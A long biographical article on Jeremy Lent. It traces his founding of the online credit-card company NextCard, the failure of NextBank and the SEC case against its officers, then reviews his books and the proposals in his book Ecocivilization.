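# Jeremy Lent: from internet credit cards to ecological civilization

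## Education, early career and the founding of NextCard, to 2000

Jeremy Lent (born in London in 1960) writes about how cultures make sense of the world and how that shapes what they do to it. He is best known today for his books *The Patterning Instinct* and *The Web of Meaning*, and for advocating an "ecological civilization", a society designed so that people and other living things can thrive. He has extended that argument to artificial intelligence in his essays. In the 1990s he was a credit-card executive and founded NextCard, a favourite during the internet boom whose bank failed in 2002.

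He earned a degree in English literature at Cambridge and an MBA at the University of Chicago, according to *Jeremy Lent*, his author page at New Society Publishers. For several years he was chief financial officer of Providian Bancorp, a San Francisco company that sold credit cards and other banking products directly to the public. Most of what NextCard did can be understood as a reworking of Providian's business.

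### Lending by post and telephone

*NextCard Reshuffles*, American Banker's autumn 2000 profile of NextCard, includes an account of the credit card business by John Hashman, who ran telemarketing at Providian and later followed Lent to NextCard. In his telling, getting a credit card had once meant going to a bank and talking to a loan officer. Providian and a few rivals, among them Capital One and MBNA, noticed that the officer's decision rested on data from the national credit bureaus, which keep records of who borrows and who repays. A lender could use those records itself to choose customers anywhere in the country, then write to them or call them. The big banks, he said, were uncomfortable lending outside their own regions and let the newcomers get ahead.

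Mailing card offers worked, but it wasted a great deal of paper. In 1998 American card issuers mailed a record 3.45 billion offers and received replies to 1.2% of them. *Conditional Approval #312* (1999) gives these figures in deciding NextCard's application to open a bank, which went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks. Cunningham also pointed out in *Real-time financial card application system*, a patent that Block Financial applied for in 1996, that a bank had to set its target group and terms long before it mailed the offers, so it had little room to experiment.

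Lent thought the web could do the same job better. He and his wife, Molly Lent, founded the company on 5 June 1996 as Internet Access Financial Corporation. Hashman joined in 1997, knowing little about the internet, and told American Banker in 2001 that it had been "Jeremy's vision that the Internet was the direct marketing channel". The first NextCard Visa went out just before Christmas 1997.

The plan rested on the assumptions that customers would cost less to recruit online than by post and that internet users, who were on the whole richer than the general population, would be better credit risks.

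### How the card worked

Someone browsing Yahoo in 1999 might see a NextCard banner ad offering a low introductory interest rate. In the early days the rate was 0% on purchases and on balances transferred from other cards. Clicking the ad led to a page describing the offer, then to a short application form.

Turning that form into a credit check was difficult because the bureaus released a report only on an exact match, with the address split into the fields their computers expected. *Method and apparatus for real time on line credit approval*, the company's patent on the process by Lent, Lent and colleagues, gives the example of a street called "North", which a program can easily mistake for a compass direction. The software guessed how to split the address, then showed the applicant the result so they could correct it. It also checked details such as whether the zip code matched the city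 before ordering any report, to avoid paying for reports ordered on bad data.

The system then drew reports from at least two of the three main credit bureaus and compared the applicant's FICO score, the standard American rating of how likely a person is to repay, with set thresholds. A low enough score could lead to rejection by itself. Otherwise the program could also consider how often the applicant had paid 60 or 90 days late, how much they owed on other cards, and how long the bureau had kept a file on them. The design in a patent may differ from the system a company runs, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose staff inspected the working operation, described the same main steps.

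The regulator put the processing time at under 30 seconds, and by autumn 2000 Hashman put it at about eight seconds. But the approval was provisional, and staff ran further fraud checks, sometimes with a telephone call, before the company mailed a card or transferred any debt.

An approved applicant usually saw up to three offers. The software set the terms individually, based on the applicant's credit record and the size of the balance they were willing to transfer. In a balance transfer, the new lender pays off what the customer owes on an old card, and the customer owes the new lender instead. NextCard kept its best terms for people who did this, and about 80% of customers did. The company expected to earn most of its revenue from interest, so it wanted "revolvers", people who carry a debt from month to month, and a transfer meant they owed it a debt from the first day. But a customer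 who had moved a balance once for a low rate could move it again when the rate went up, and the company admitted it did not know how many would stay.

Lent and Hashman regarded tracking customers after the sale as their real advantage. The software recorded which banner on which site had brought each customer, then tracked whether that person was approved, transferred a balance and kept up the payments. Managers could then buy more of the advertisements that brought profitable customers and drop the rest, a continuous adjustment that was impossible in a mailing campaign. According to American Banker's *NextCard Results Dazzle*, the company tested 200,000 advertisements on more than 500 sites in 2000 and placed about three billion banners, buttons and e-mails a month. Lent told the paper that the approach was "a lot more sophisticated" than looking at response rates, which could mislead because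 an advertisement that drew many clicks from people who never repaid was worse than one that nobody clicked on.

### Was it the first?

NextCard called its product the "First True Internet Visa", a slogan that is hard to test. In its *Form 10-Q* (1999), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, NextCard made the narrower claim that it was the first to offer an online approval system for a Visa card.

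NextCard was not the first card company to do business online. American Express gave cardholders access to their accounts through America Online in January 1995, as American Banker's *Issuers Expanding Presence on the Internet* recorded. Hashman said that First USA, another large card issuer, was already doing "a little bit" on the internet when he joined. NextCard was also not alone in its idea. In Cunningham's 1996 design, applicants filled in a web form, received a score calculated from live bureau data and chose among offers on the screen. But the design was a marketplace for many banks, and the bank whose offer the applicant accepted still had to process the application afterwards. The patent is also not evidence that anyone was running such a service.

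The press mostly accepted NextCard's narrower claim, that it was the first to offer instant approval. American Banker wrote in autumn 2000 that NextCard "claims to be" the first, but by the following year it was stating this as fact about Visa cards in the United States, without explaining the change. An InternetNews reporter tried the system for *NextCard Quietly Builds A Business* and got an answer in under a minute, which confirms the speed but not that NextCard was first. The claim is therefore plausible for instant, provisional approval of a Visa card in the United States, but wrong for online credit cards in general.

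### Where the money came from

At first NextCard marketed credit cards, while Heritage Bank of Commerce in San Jose issued them and held the loans. NextCard took half of the profit or loss. In January 1999, NextCard began buying the loans with borrowed money.

NextCard's main source of funds was securitization, in which a lender sells a pool of loans to a trust, which pays for them by issuing bonds to investors. The cardholders' payments then repay the bonds. The seller usually keeps a share of the pool that ranks behind the bondholders, so it bears losses before they do. *Division of Resolutions and Receiverships' Resolution and Management of Credit Card Portfolios* (2003), from the Office of Inspector General of the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, explains this arrangement using NextCard's bank as its example. In May 1999 NextCard opened a $300 million facility of this general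 kind with Barclays. A lender that funds itself this way can grow quickly with little money of its own, as long as investors keep trusting the loans.

When the regulator conditionally approved a bank for NextCard that same month, it judged that the business had "a reasonable chance for success" but called the risk of running short of funds relatively high. For the first three years it required capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) of at least 6.5% of all the loans and other assets under management, including loans the bank had sold to trusts. It also capped securitization at 73% of the bank's card loans. In September NextCard paid $7.0 million for Textron National Bank, a dormant institution with a single deposit of about $540,000, and turned it into NextBank, with Lent as its chief executive. The bank could run only a credit card business and accept only deposits of $100,000 or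 more.

Venture capital firms and individuals had by then invested $55 million, and Jeremy and Molly Lent held 10.75% of the company shortly before it went public. NextCard first planned to raise $65 million from the stock market. On 14 May 1999 it sold six million shares at $20 each, raising $120 million. When the sale closed five days later, the total was 6.9 million shares and $138 million before costs. The share price peaked at $53.13 that November, on the day NextCard announced a joint card with Amazon. At that afternoon's price of $48, InternetNews' *NextCard Banking on Amazon.com Deal* (1999) put the company's market value at 185 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

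### Growth, and the state of the two assumptions

NextCard had 40,000 active accounts after its first 15 months, 135,000 at the end of September 1999 and 577,000 a year later. Its managed loans, the total its cardholders owed regardless of who held the debt, rose from $268 million to $1.093 billion in the year to September 2000. Its losses also grew, from $16.1 million in 1998 to $52.4 million in the first nine months of 1999. By autumn 2000 management expected a profit late in 2001, about a year sooner than it had forecast when the company went public.

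Cheap recruitment was the easier of the two assumptions to check, and the early figures did not support it. In American Banker's *NextCard Stock Rises on 'Buy' Ratings by Its Three IPO Underwriters*, from 1999, the consultant Michele Turkel put the cost of an account at $60 to $80 for traditional card companies and called NextCard's accounts "virtually free". Yet the company spent $16.4 million on marketing and advertising in the first nine months of that year, or about $121 for each of the 135,000 cardholders it had at the end of the period, including those it had signed up in 1998. This figure is rough, since some of the spending went on building a brand and may have paid off later. The Amazon agreement then committed NextCard to at least $85 million in recruitment fees over five years, subject to performance conditions.

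It was much harder to tell whether internet users were better borrowers. The company's reports measure delinquencies and charge-offs. A loan is delinquent when the minimum payment has not arrived by the date on the statement. A charge-off is a loan that the lender has written off as a loss, which NextCard generally did once a payment was 180 days overdue. In the third quarter of 1999, its charge-offs ran at a yearly rate of 1.72% of managed loans, compared with a recent industry rate of about 6%.

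The theory may deserve very little of the credit for this. Because a bad loan counts as a loss only after six months, most of the write-offs in any quarter come from loans made well before it, while the total they are measured against includes everything lent since. A lender growing as fast as NextCard will show a low loss rate almost whatever the quality of its customers. NextCard told investors that most of its loans were less than a year old and that it expected losses to rise as they aged. It also warned that lenders had little experience of internet borrowers as a group, and that these borrowers might default or commit fraud more often than other people. By the third quarter of 2000 the charge-off rate was 2.7%, up from 2.2% three months earlier. Hashman said that this was in line with comparable companies and natural for a growing portfolio. But growth by itself lowers the rate, which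 rises as the loans age.

NextCard's shares fell to $5.25 in August 2000 after a critical report on the company, and had recovered only to about $10 by mid-October.

Lent was no longer chief executive when that happened. In late July 2000 he handed the post to Hashman, who had been president since March. The company's filing of 24 July attributed the decision to his wife's medical condition. Only the previous November, NextCard had told investors that losing Lent would hurt it more than losing any other employee. American Banker reported that Hashman was less enthusiastic than Lent had been about taking NextBank into other kinds of banking. Lent stayed on as chairman and took the new title of chief strategy officer, and Hashman said that autumn that they still talked several times a week.

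## The failure of NextCard and the case against its officers, 2000 to 2006

On NextCard's quarterly results call on 25 October 2000, Lent spoke briefly as chairman and then handed over to Hashman, American Banker reported. The next day NextBank's board adopted a detailed resolution to correct the bank's risk management, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had insisted on it. NextCard also promised that day to put more capital into the bank if the bank ever ran short. According to the OCC (2002), the bank was unable to carry out the resolution. The OCC closed the bank fifteen months later.

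### Weaker borrowers than expected

The OCC found that NextBank's loans were of lower quality than its business plan had projected. The hope that internet users would be better borrowers had proved wrong. Unlike Providian, which chose whom to write to, NextCard advertised to everybody and relied on its software to turn away bad risks. This may have made its loans worse, because people whom other lenders have refused have more reason than most to answer an advertisement for credit.

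The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a similar point when it sued Lent and four other officers in 2004. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Legal and Equitable Relief* noted that anyone with internet access could apply, including people already in financial difficulty. The complaint also contains internal figures and emails from late 2000 and 2001, which are part of allegations that never went to trial.

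Hashman was tracking a "six-month lag" loss rate. Judging by its name, it compared current losses with the smaller pool of loans NextCard had held six months earlier. That would remove much of the effect of growth, which lowered the published rate. In an email to Lent on 11 November 2000, Hashman put the lagged rate at about 6.5%, more than twice the 2.7% NextCard had just published.

Bad loans helped use up the $300 million of capital that NextCard had put into the bank, and the OCC said that high operating expenses did too. *NextBank Failure*, by FDIC officials in Asset Securitization Report, added that almost from the start NextBank had spent more on servicing the loans in its securitization trust than it earned in fees for the work.

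### Bad loans as fraud losses

A lender that writes off a loan records a credit loss if the borrower cannot pay, and a fraud loss if a thief opened the account in someone else's name. NextCard reported credit losses on a separate line, which analysts followed closely, and put fraud losses under "other expenses".

According to the SEC, NextCard moved about $1.4 million of bad loans into the fraud category for the first quarter of 2001 because the cardholders had never made a payment. For the second quarter it moved another $2.3 million owed by customers who had filed for bankruptcy. The company's collections contractor saw grounds to challenge those filings as fraudulent. A missed first payment can be a sign of fraud, since someone using a stolen identity does not intend to pay, but a real customer who has run out of money may miss it too.

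Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender holds $1 billion of card loans and writes off $15 million in a quarter, a yearly rate of 6%. If it relabels $4 million of that as fraud, its credit losses fall to $11 million and the rate to 4.4%. The lender has still lost $15 million, and the $4 million still appears under "other expenses", but the business looks healthier to anyone following the credit loss rate. Relabeling can also reduce the reserve, the money a lender sets aside for future bad loans. If the lender reserves for a year of credit losses at the current rate, it would set aside $44 million instead of $60 million, which raises its reported profit.

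### Why the bank ran short of capital

A bank that sells a loan to a trust usually needs to hold little or no capital against it, because the trust's investors now bear most of the risk. But NextBank was buying supposedly fraudulent accounts back from its trust at full face value, although it could expect to collect very little on them. If these were ordinary defaults rather than fraud, the bank was absorbing credit losses that belonged to the trust. The OCC therefore treated the original sales as "with recourse", meaning that the seller keeps the risk, and NextBank could no longer use a rule that limits the capital a bank needs against loans it has sold.

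NextCard later reported that this decision added about $537.5 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The total reached $2.1 billion at the end of September 2001. The bank's capital was now less than 6% of that amount, which made the bank "significantly undercapitalized" under federal rules. A "well capitalized" bank needed 10%.

The ruling on recourse cannot explain the whole shortfall. NextCard's capital was less than 6% of $2.1 billion in assets, or less than $126 million. Without the extra $537.5 million in assets, the ratio would still have been no more than about 8%. NextCard had also lost $53.1 million in the third quarter, and the OCC had required it to reserve for twelve months of expected losses.

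NextCard disputed the decision. It said the OCC had not ruled out fraud, only concluded that the bank needed to check each account before calling it fraud. In a statement that InternetNews' *NextCard Stock Crashes* reproduced, the company attributed "a substantial portion" of the losses to internet-specific fraudulent applications. It also said its professional advisers thought the bank should be able to cure the problem with the trust. When the OCC closed the bank, it said the delinquencies were "actually attributable to credit quality problems". After that, NextCard considered any further appeal impractical.

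### From the announcement to the bankruptcy

NextCard told investors on 31 October 2001 that the bank was significantly undercapitalized and that it had hired Goldman Sachs to find a buyer for the company. Its shares closed at $0.87 that day, down 84% from $5.35 the day before.

Hashman defended the business in American Banker's *NextCard — Pressed by FDIC, OCC — Up for Sale*. He said it had been on course to break even that quarter, and that regulators expected small companies to hold more reserves and use more conservative accounting than large ones. Ken Kerr, an analyst at GartnerGroup, thought instant approval had made NextCard an easy target for fraud. The newspaper gave the charge-off rate as 4.92% for the second quarter under the old accounting and 7.98% for the third under the new. The SEC put the third-quarter rate at 7.89% and said it would have been 6.13% under NextCard's old accounting,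 which was still about a quarter higher than the second-quarter rate.

On 15 November the OCC issued its *Prompt Corrective Action Directive* (2001), which required NextBank to produce a plan to raise its core capital to 12% of risk-weighted assets by the end of the year. The bank also had to commit to a sale, merger or liquidation at no cost to the deposit insurer if the plan failed. No buyer came forward. On 7 February 2002 the OCC closed NextBank, which had assets of about $700 million and deposits of about $550 million, and appointed the FDIC as receiver to wind it up. In March NextCard dismissed 546 people, about 90% of its staff, though 465 of them received offers of temporary work with an FDIC contractor.

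In July, the FDIC sold the loans the bank still owned, about $190 million, for $126 million. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that the agency could not even give away the bank's share of the trust, because the trust owed its bondholders more than its loans would fetch. About 800,000 customers lost the use of their cards that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators to Shut Down NextCard Accounts Today*. NextCard itself declared bankruptcy in November 2002 and moved to liquidation after failing to reorganize. The Los Angeles Times' *NextCard Goes From Reorganization to Liquidation* put creditors' claims at $464 million, of which the company expected to pay between $2.9 million and $18.4 million.

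The FDIC (2002) estimated in July 2002 that the bank's failure would cost $300 million to $400 million, paid from the agency's insurance fund, which insured banks finance. By September 2004, the estimate had fallen to $253.5 million.

In *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004), the Treasury's inspector general reviewed NextBank and six other failed institutions. The inspector general attributed NextBank's failure to poor management, poor loans and weak accounting, and did not list fraud among the causes. The omission is limited evidence either way, because the inspector general also warned that internal fraud often comes to light only years after a bank fails. The review also criticised the OCC for failing to establish the bank's true condition, verify information or follow up its own earlier criticisms.

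### The SEC's allegations

On 28 September 2004, four months after that review, the SEC filed civil charges against Lent, Hashman, president Yinzi Cai, chief financial officer Bruce Rigione and controller Douglas Wachtel. It alleged that, from at least November 2000, the five knew losses were higher than expected and hid this through undisclosed accounting changes made after each quarter ended.

The SEC said that NextCard, besides moving loans into the fraud category, reclassified overdue loans as "held for sale", which kept them out of its loss figures. For the last quarter of 2000 it published a charge-off rate of 3.10%, down from 4.46% on its books before the change. It reported a loss of 37 cents a share instead of 42, when analysts had expected a loss of 38 cents.

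In the second quarter of 2001 NextCard also began to reserve for nine months of losses instead of twelve. The SEC said this cut the necessary reserve by at least $5 million to $8 million. That is 9 to 15 cents a share on about 53 million shares, in a quarter when the company beat the analysts' forecast by 2 cents.

The SEC said that reclassifying the disputed bankruptcies let NextCard understate its second-quarter charge-off rate by 29%, which is hard to reconcile with the SEC's other figures. The SEC gave the rate before that change as 5.29%, and the published rate of 4.92% is only 7% lower. The 29% may include the effect of earlier reclassifications.

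The allegations about Lent mostly concern what he was told and what he approved. Hashman sent him weekly emails about the difficulty of meeting analysts' expectations. In January 2001 Hashman forwarded him the proposed "held for sale" changes and advised him to look at the numbers without them, which did "not look good". Lent then helped to prepare or review the earnings release, signed the annual report and joined the call with analysts, where the SEC said he and Hashman gave the impression that loss rates were stable. He allegedly also helped with the next two quarterly announcements, though the SEC did not list him among the speakers on the analyst calls for those quarters. The phrase "accounting gimmickry", which the SEC quoted prominently, came from Hashman's handwritten notes.

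The SEC also accused Lent of insider trading. Between February and August 2001 he transferred shares to the Lent Family Trust, which he and his wife controlled, and the trust sold them for about $7 million. The sales followed a Rule 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of trades that an insider sets in advance. Lent initially scheduled sales of 220,000 shares a quarter and raised the number to 415,000 in June. Such a plan protects an insider only if he has no important undisclosed information when he adopts it, and the SEC alleged that Lent did. It also alleged that during 2000 and 2001 he had told employees not to sell their shares because doing so would depress the price.

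Hashman's attorney told the Los Angeles Times that Hashman expected to clear his name (*SEC Sues Former NextCard Executives*). Lent's attorney did not immediately return the newspaper's calls.

### The settlements

All five officers settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC announced the terms on 8 November 2006 in *Jeremy R. Lent et al*.

In its *Final Judgment of Permanent Injunction and Other Relief Against Jeremy R. Lent* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Lent to pay $894,000, made up of $800,000 for "losses avoided as a result of the conduct alleged", $44,000 in interest and a $50,000 penalty. The judge also permanently barred him from violating Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which prohibit obtaining money through misleading statements and engaging in practices that deceive buyers of securities.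 The SEC said its claims under these provisions involved negligent conduct. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so such claims do not require proof of intent to deceive.

The SEC and Lent agreed to dismiss the remaining claims against him with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring them again. These included the charge of intentional fraud under Section 17(a)(1) and the fraud and insider trading claims under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. Neither Lent nor the family trust paid anything on the dismissed claims.

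| Officer | Payment | Injunction | Bar on serving as officer or director of a public company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Lent | $894,000 | Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) only | None |
| John Hashman | $208,072 | Antifraud, reporting and record-keeping provisions | Permanent |
| Yinzi Cai | $172,257 | Antifraud provisions | None |
| Douglas Wachtel | $93,223 | Antifraud, reporting and record-keeping provisions | Five years |
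| Bruce Rigione | $50,000 | Antifraud, reporting and record-keeping provisions | Five years |

Lent paid more than the other four combined, but his injunction covered only the two provisions tied to negligence, while the injunctions against the others all included Section 10(b). The SEC had asked the court to bar all five from running public companies. Wachtel also accepted a five-year suspension from practising as an accountant before the SEC.

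Shareholders had begun suing within days of the October 2001 announcement. Berman DeValerio's *Focus on Financial Reporting in Class Action Against NextCard Inc* (2001), a notice from a law firm seeking clients for the case, summarised their allegation that NextCard had called its bank "well capitalized" when it was $140 million short of that standard. They also accused Lent of selling $7.5 million of stock on inside information, and a further $8.2 million through the family trust. These sums are larger than the SEC's, but the shareholders' claims covered a longer period, starting in March 2000. NextCard denied the claims.

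The company's auditor, Ernst & Young, settled with the shareholders in September 2005, and Lent settled separately on 25 April 2007. On 5 February 2008, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved payments to 1,037 claimants and closed the case. Its *Order Approving Distribution of Settlement Funds and Dismissing Action with Prejudice* does not state how much Lent paid.

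## The turn to writing and the four books

While the lawsuits over NextCard continued, Lent spent much of his time reading, which he had barely done while in business. He described those years in an interview with Andrea Hiott, Love and Philosophy's *Pattern, Meaning and Integration with author Jeremy Lent* (2024). He told her he had left to look after his wife full time, and that the company crashed within a year or two. He left more gradually than this suggests, staying on as chairman at first.

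Lent now regards his business career as a detour. At Cambridge he had lived in a squat with Italian anarchists, and at 21 he went to America in search of the counterculture. Building a company was exciting, he said, but "I felt it wasn't me". After the company failed, he decided that his next work had to mean something to him, and that he would not take that meaning from a guru or anyone else.

He wanted to know the origins of ideas that people take for granted, such as God, the soul, or the belief that humans differ from the rest of nature. When a book convinced him, he looked for the best book on the other side, then followed the footnotes to the original sources. This took him from modern philosophy through ancient history to cognitive science and evolutionary biology. He hoped to find a single book that fitted it all together, and eventually his own notes became one.

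His first published book, though, was a novel, *Requiem of the Human Soul*, set in the late 22nd century, when most people are genetically enhanced and the rest, known as Primals, are mostly poor. The United Nations is about to approve the extinction of the Primals. Eusebio Franklin, a schoolteacher, has to defend them at a special session and decide whether to commit an act of mass terrorism to save them, according to ReadingGroupGuides' *Requiem of the Human Soul*. Lent makes the case against the Primals a serious one. Foreword Reviews' *Requiem of the Human Soul* describes how Eusebio must consider that the enhanced people may be happy and purposeful while most of his own kind live in misery.

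### The argument of *The Patterning Instinct*

Lent's first nonfiction book, *The Patterning Instinct* (2017), starts with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. He says it is more developed in humans than in any other mammal, and that it drives people to find patterns in the world and so give it meaning. This drive is the "patterning instinct" of the title. Lent thinks a culture's view of the world joins some things together and leaves others out, as any pattern does. Someone who has learned to see a constellation, for example, sees a few bright stars as a group and stops noticing the faint ones between them.

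Lent turns next to language, drawing on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people understand abstract things through metaphors rooted in bodily experience, as when they say that prices "rise". A root metaphor is an image of this kind that shapes how a whole culture thinks. Lent claims that language encourages some thoughts over others, but not that it dictates thought. One of his examples, which Ellis recounts in *‘The Patterning Instinct’ by Jeremy Lent*, is an Australian Aboriginal language whose speakers use north, south, east and west instead of left and right. They keep track of direction in a way that speakers of other languages often cannot.

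Root metaphors then shape values, and values shape how people act. Lent believes that early hunter-gatherers thought of nature as a parent who always gives. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *This Take on Humanity’s Future Might Blow Your Mindset* explains that he links their sense of closeness to the world to their fairly equal societies, but also links the image of the giving parent to overhunting. People who expect nature to provide for ever have little reason to limit their hunting. People's actions change their circumstances, which in turn change the culture.

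Lent's main example is the difference between Europe and China. European thinkers from Plato to Descartes separated mind from body and humans from nature. By the 17th century, Europeans were describing nature as a machine or as something to conquer. A machine has no interests, so its owner can take it apart or use it up without wronging it. Lent traces the habit of domination back to the speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages, who probably bred horses on the steppe about 5,000 years ago. This is the most speculative part of the book, since scholars still dispute how those people lived and how their languages spread.

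Lent writes that Chinese thinkers saw heaven, earth and humanity as a single "harmonic web of life", a phrase Findlay quotes from *The Patterning Instinct*. Lent is especially drawn to the Neo-Confucian philosophers of the Song dynasty (960–1279), who held that everything consists of *qi* (energy and matter) and *li* (the patterns that organise it). This view gives people a reason to consider what else their actions will disturb.

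Lent uses two sets of voyages to illustrate the difference he thinks this made. In 1405 Admiral Zheng led an enormous Chinese fleet into the Indian Ocean, where he helped set up embassies but did not try to exploit the places he reached. Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with three small ships and was soon thinking about how to profit from the people he met. Lent concludes that Europeans were more inclined to use knowledge to gain power, and the Chinese to maintain stability. He allows for exceptions, which he calls "moonlight traditions", including Heraclitus, Leonardo da Vinci and Leibniz.

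### Do ideas drive history?

Ellis, who admired the book's ambition, found a counter-example two pages before Lent's conclusion about the voyages. Lent reports that China conscripted an estimated five million peasants to build the Grand Canal and half of them died. This looks very much like using knowledge to gain power over people and land. Ellis acknowledged that Lent claims only a stronger tendency in Europe, but it is hard to establish such a tendency by comparing two admirals.

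Ellis also argued that Lent confuses metaphors with beliefs. A person who thinks of nature as a resource may use it up or ration it, so the metaphor alone does not explain the behaviour. Much of Lent's evidence also comes from philosophers, whose ideals may be poor evidence of how their neighbours or rulers behaved. A society may praise harmony because it has little of it. Ellis suspected Lent of sometimes idealising the East. He preferred his own theory, in which the damage comes from treating any belief as the whole truth, a failing he finds in every culture.

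Brendan Montague, the editor of The Ecologist, thought Lent had neglected material causes. In *Beating the system*, he preferred Ian Morris's argument in *Why the West Rules – For Now* (2010) that large groups of people behave much the same everywhere and that geography explains the differences between regions. Montague thought this better explained why modern science advanced in one region at a particular time. He also pointed out that Lent praises a philosophy that unites *li* and *qi*, yet lets the *li* of ideas determine history and gives little weight to the *qi* of economies and geography.

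Lent does not appear to have answered either reviewer directly, but he had anticipated Montague's objection. In a passage that a reader copied into Anagora's *The Patterning Instinct*, an online collection of notes, he calls the materialist view of history "half right" because the environment shapes thought but thought also shapes the environment. He gave material causes more room in *If we want to prosper, we need new meaning in life*, an essay for Montague's magazine, where he blames political lobbying and the cost of replacing infrastructure such as petrol stations, as well as unconscious ways of thinking. He also points to the stock market, where investors value oil companies mainly on their reserves, even though the companies could use only about a fifth of those reserves if warming were kept to 2 degrees.

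This answers the charge that Lent ignores material causes, but it leaves less for metaphors to explain. A network of petrol stations is expensive to replace whatever its owners think of nature. The hunter-gatherers he describes saw nature as a generous parent and overhunted anyway. The voyages cannot settle the matter, because China and Europe differed in geography, wealth and government as well as philosophy. Lent makes a reasonable case that a culture's metaphors make some choices easier to imagine than others, but he has much weaker evidence that these metaphors are the root cause of the ecological crisis.

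### What *The Web of Meaning* adds

Lent describes his three nonfiction books as a kind of trilogy. In a Scientific American interview, *A new book debunks the myth of human selfishness*, he told Feltman that *The Patterning Instinct* was the diagnosis and *The Web of Meaning* (2021) set out an alternative worldview.

He begins with reductionism, the method of understanding something by breaking it into parts. Lent accepts the method but objects to the belief that it is the only valid way to understand anything, which he calls "ontological reductionism". Systems sciences such as ecology and complexity theory study the connections between parts. For example, a biologist could know everything about one starling's anatomy and still be unable to explain the shape of a flock, which depends on how the birds respond to one another.

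For Lent, this is where science meets Buddhism, Taoism and Indigenous traditions, which have long taught that living things depend on each other. In his previous book, he had already named the combination "liology", after the Neo-Confucian *li*. He uses it to define spirituality without anything supernatural, as the search for meaning in the connections between things, and to reinterpret some old teachings. He told Hiott's listeners that only the *fixed* self is a delusion, a view close to Buddhism that also suits a science of systems that keep changing. From Taoism he takes the idea that opposites such as yin and yang can be parts of one whole.

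He applies the same thinking to the mind. Humans have what he calls "animate consciousness", the bodily awareness they share with other animals, and "conceptual consciousness", which comes from the prefrontal cortex and deals in abstractions. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes the split between them as the first of the separations Lent traces through history. He wants people to reunite the two without giving up abstract thought.

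The parallels are real, but they prove less than Lent suggests when he calls this worldview "highly scientifically rigorous". The methods ecologists use to show that species depend on one another cannot show that a Taoist account of the cosmos is correct, or how people ought to live. Ellis had made a related criticism of *The Patterning Instinct*, arguing that no belief about the universe as a whole leads directly to a practical decision.

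### *Ecocivilization*

Lent moved on to practical decisions in *Ecocivilization*, which Melville House published on 26 May 2026. He did not coin the term "ecological civilization". In *Toward an Ecological Civilization*, Gare credits Chinese environmentalists with calling for one. A 2015 conference on the idea in California drew 1,500 people, according to *Ecological Civilization Vision*, a page on the writer David Korten's website. In a magazine essay that the EcoDesign Collective discussed with him in 2021, Lent defined an ecological civilization as one based on "all-encompassing symbiosis" between human society and nature.

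Lent says the world runs on a faulty "operating system", a set of assumptions so familiar that people no longer notice them. It treats nature as a resource and people as selfish competitors, and works as a "wealth pump" that moves the proceeds of everyone's work to a tiny elite. In his essay "Toward an Ecocivilization", which P2P Foundation Wiki's *Ecocivilization* quotes at length, Lent argues that neoliberalism, the belief in unrestrained markets, has made this arrangement look like human nature. He borrows the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci's idea of "cultural hegemony", in which a ruling class uses schools and the media to make its order seem inevitable.

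Lent takes his design principles from ecosystems because they have sustained themselves for millions of years. The most important is mutually beneficial symbiosis, as when a bee feeds from a flower and pollinates it. He wants economies and institutions to work this way. But ecosystems also involve predation and parasitism, so his choice to copy symbiosis rests on his values as well as on biology.

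His proposal for companies is the most detailed. In *An Excerpt from Ecocivilization*, Lent compares the corporation to an AI that pursues the wrong goal, because it maximises returns to shareholders whatever the harm to others. Under his plan, every corporation above a certain size would need a charter that expired after five years. To renew it, the company would have to show that it had served people and the planet as well as making a profit. A panel chosen by lottery from employees, customers and people living near its operations would decide whether it had.

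The panel could also renew a charter with conditions. Suppose a chemical company polluted a river and failed to clean it up by the panel's deadline. The company could keep operating, but people living along the river would receive some of its shares and seats on its board. Lent calls this an "equity fine" and admits that hardly anyone has tried it.

Parts of the scheme have precedents. Eighteenth-century charters often had expiry dates. Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country, employs about 80,000 people and, Lent says, pays its highest earner at most about six times as much as its lowest. It shows that a large enterprise can work for its employees, but not that a government could impose such a structure on companies that already have shareholders.

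Lent's legal history is less reliable. He says the Supreme Court established shareholder primacy in American law in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* in 1919. The Michigan Supreme Court decided that case, which was about unpaid dividends, and American courts generally give directors wide freedom to consider other interests. Lent, who once ran a listed company, also expects his plan to free executives to follow their consciences, because their competitors would face the same rules. That would be true only if companies could not avoid the rules by moving to a country without them.

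The essay adds three other "structural cornerstones". One is a universal basic income, which Lent prefers to call a "social dividend" because everybody has inherited the knowledge and infrastructure that earlier generations built. He also wants randomly selected citizens' assemblies to take over much of the work of elected politicians, and he would give nature legal rights, as Ecuador did in its 2008 constitution and New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. Lent insists that these reforms depend on each other, and warns that existing interests would capture a social dividend if corporate charters stayed as they are. If he is right, testing one reform at a time will reveal little about how they would work together, and introducing them together is much harder.

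*Ecocivilization* also has a chapter on technology. According to Shepherd Express' review of the book, Lent objects that digital platforms watch their users and spread malicious propaganda because outrage brings in advertising money. He thinks society could use the same networks and data for everyone's benefit. The reviewer wanted to know how, and doubted that politicians or technology executives would make it happen. In October 2026, Lent extended his criticism of Big Tech to AI in Resilience's *AI and Ecocivilization*.

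### Reviews and the forum exchange

The Shepherd Express reviewer called Lent's rhetoric "often brilliant" but the book's utopianism "inescapable", since a few malicious people could block progress at any stage. Lent's unlikely model for success is the Mont Pelerin Society, which economists founded in 1947 to promote free markets. Its members spent decades building support in universities, think tanks and the press. The reviewer noted that wealthy donors paid for this, whereas Lent is counting on the "hearts and minds of billions of people".

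Most of the other published responses came from people who already shared his outlook. The environmental writer Bill McKibben supplied a quotation for Penguin Random House's *Ecocivilization* page, and the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt called Lent a soulmate in Resilience's *The politics of hope in a broken world* (2026).

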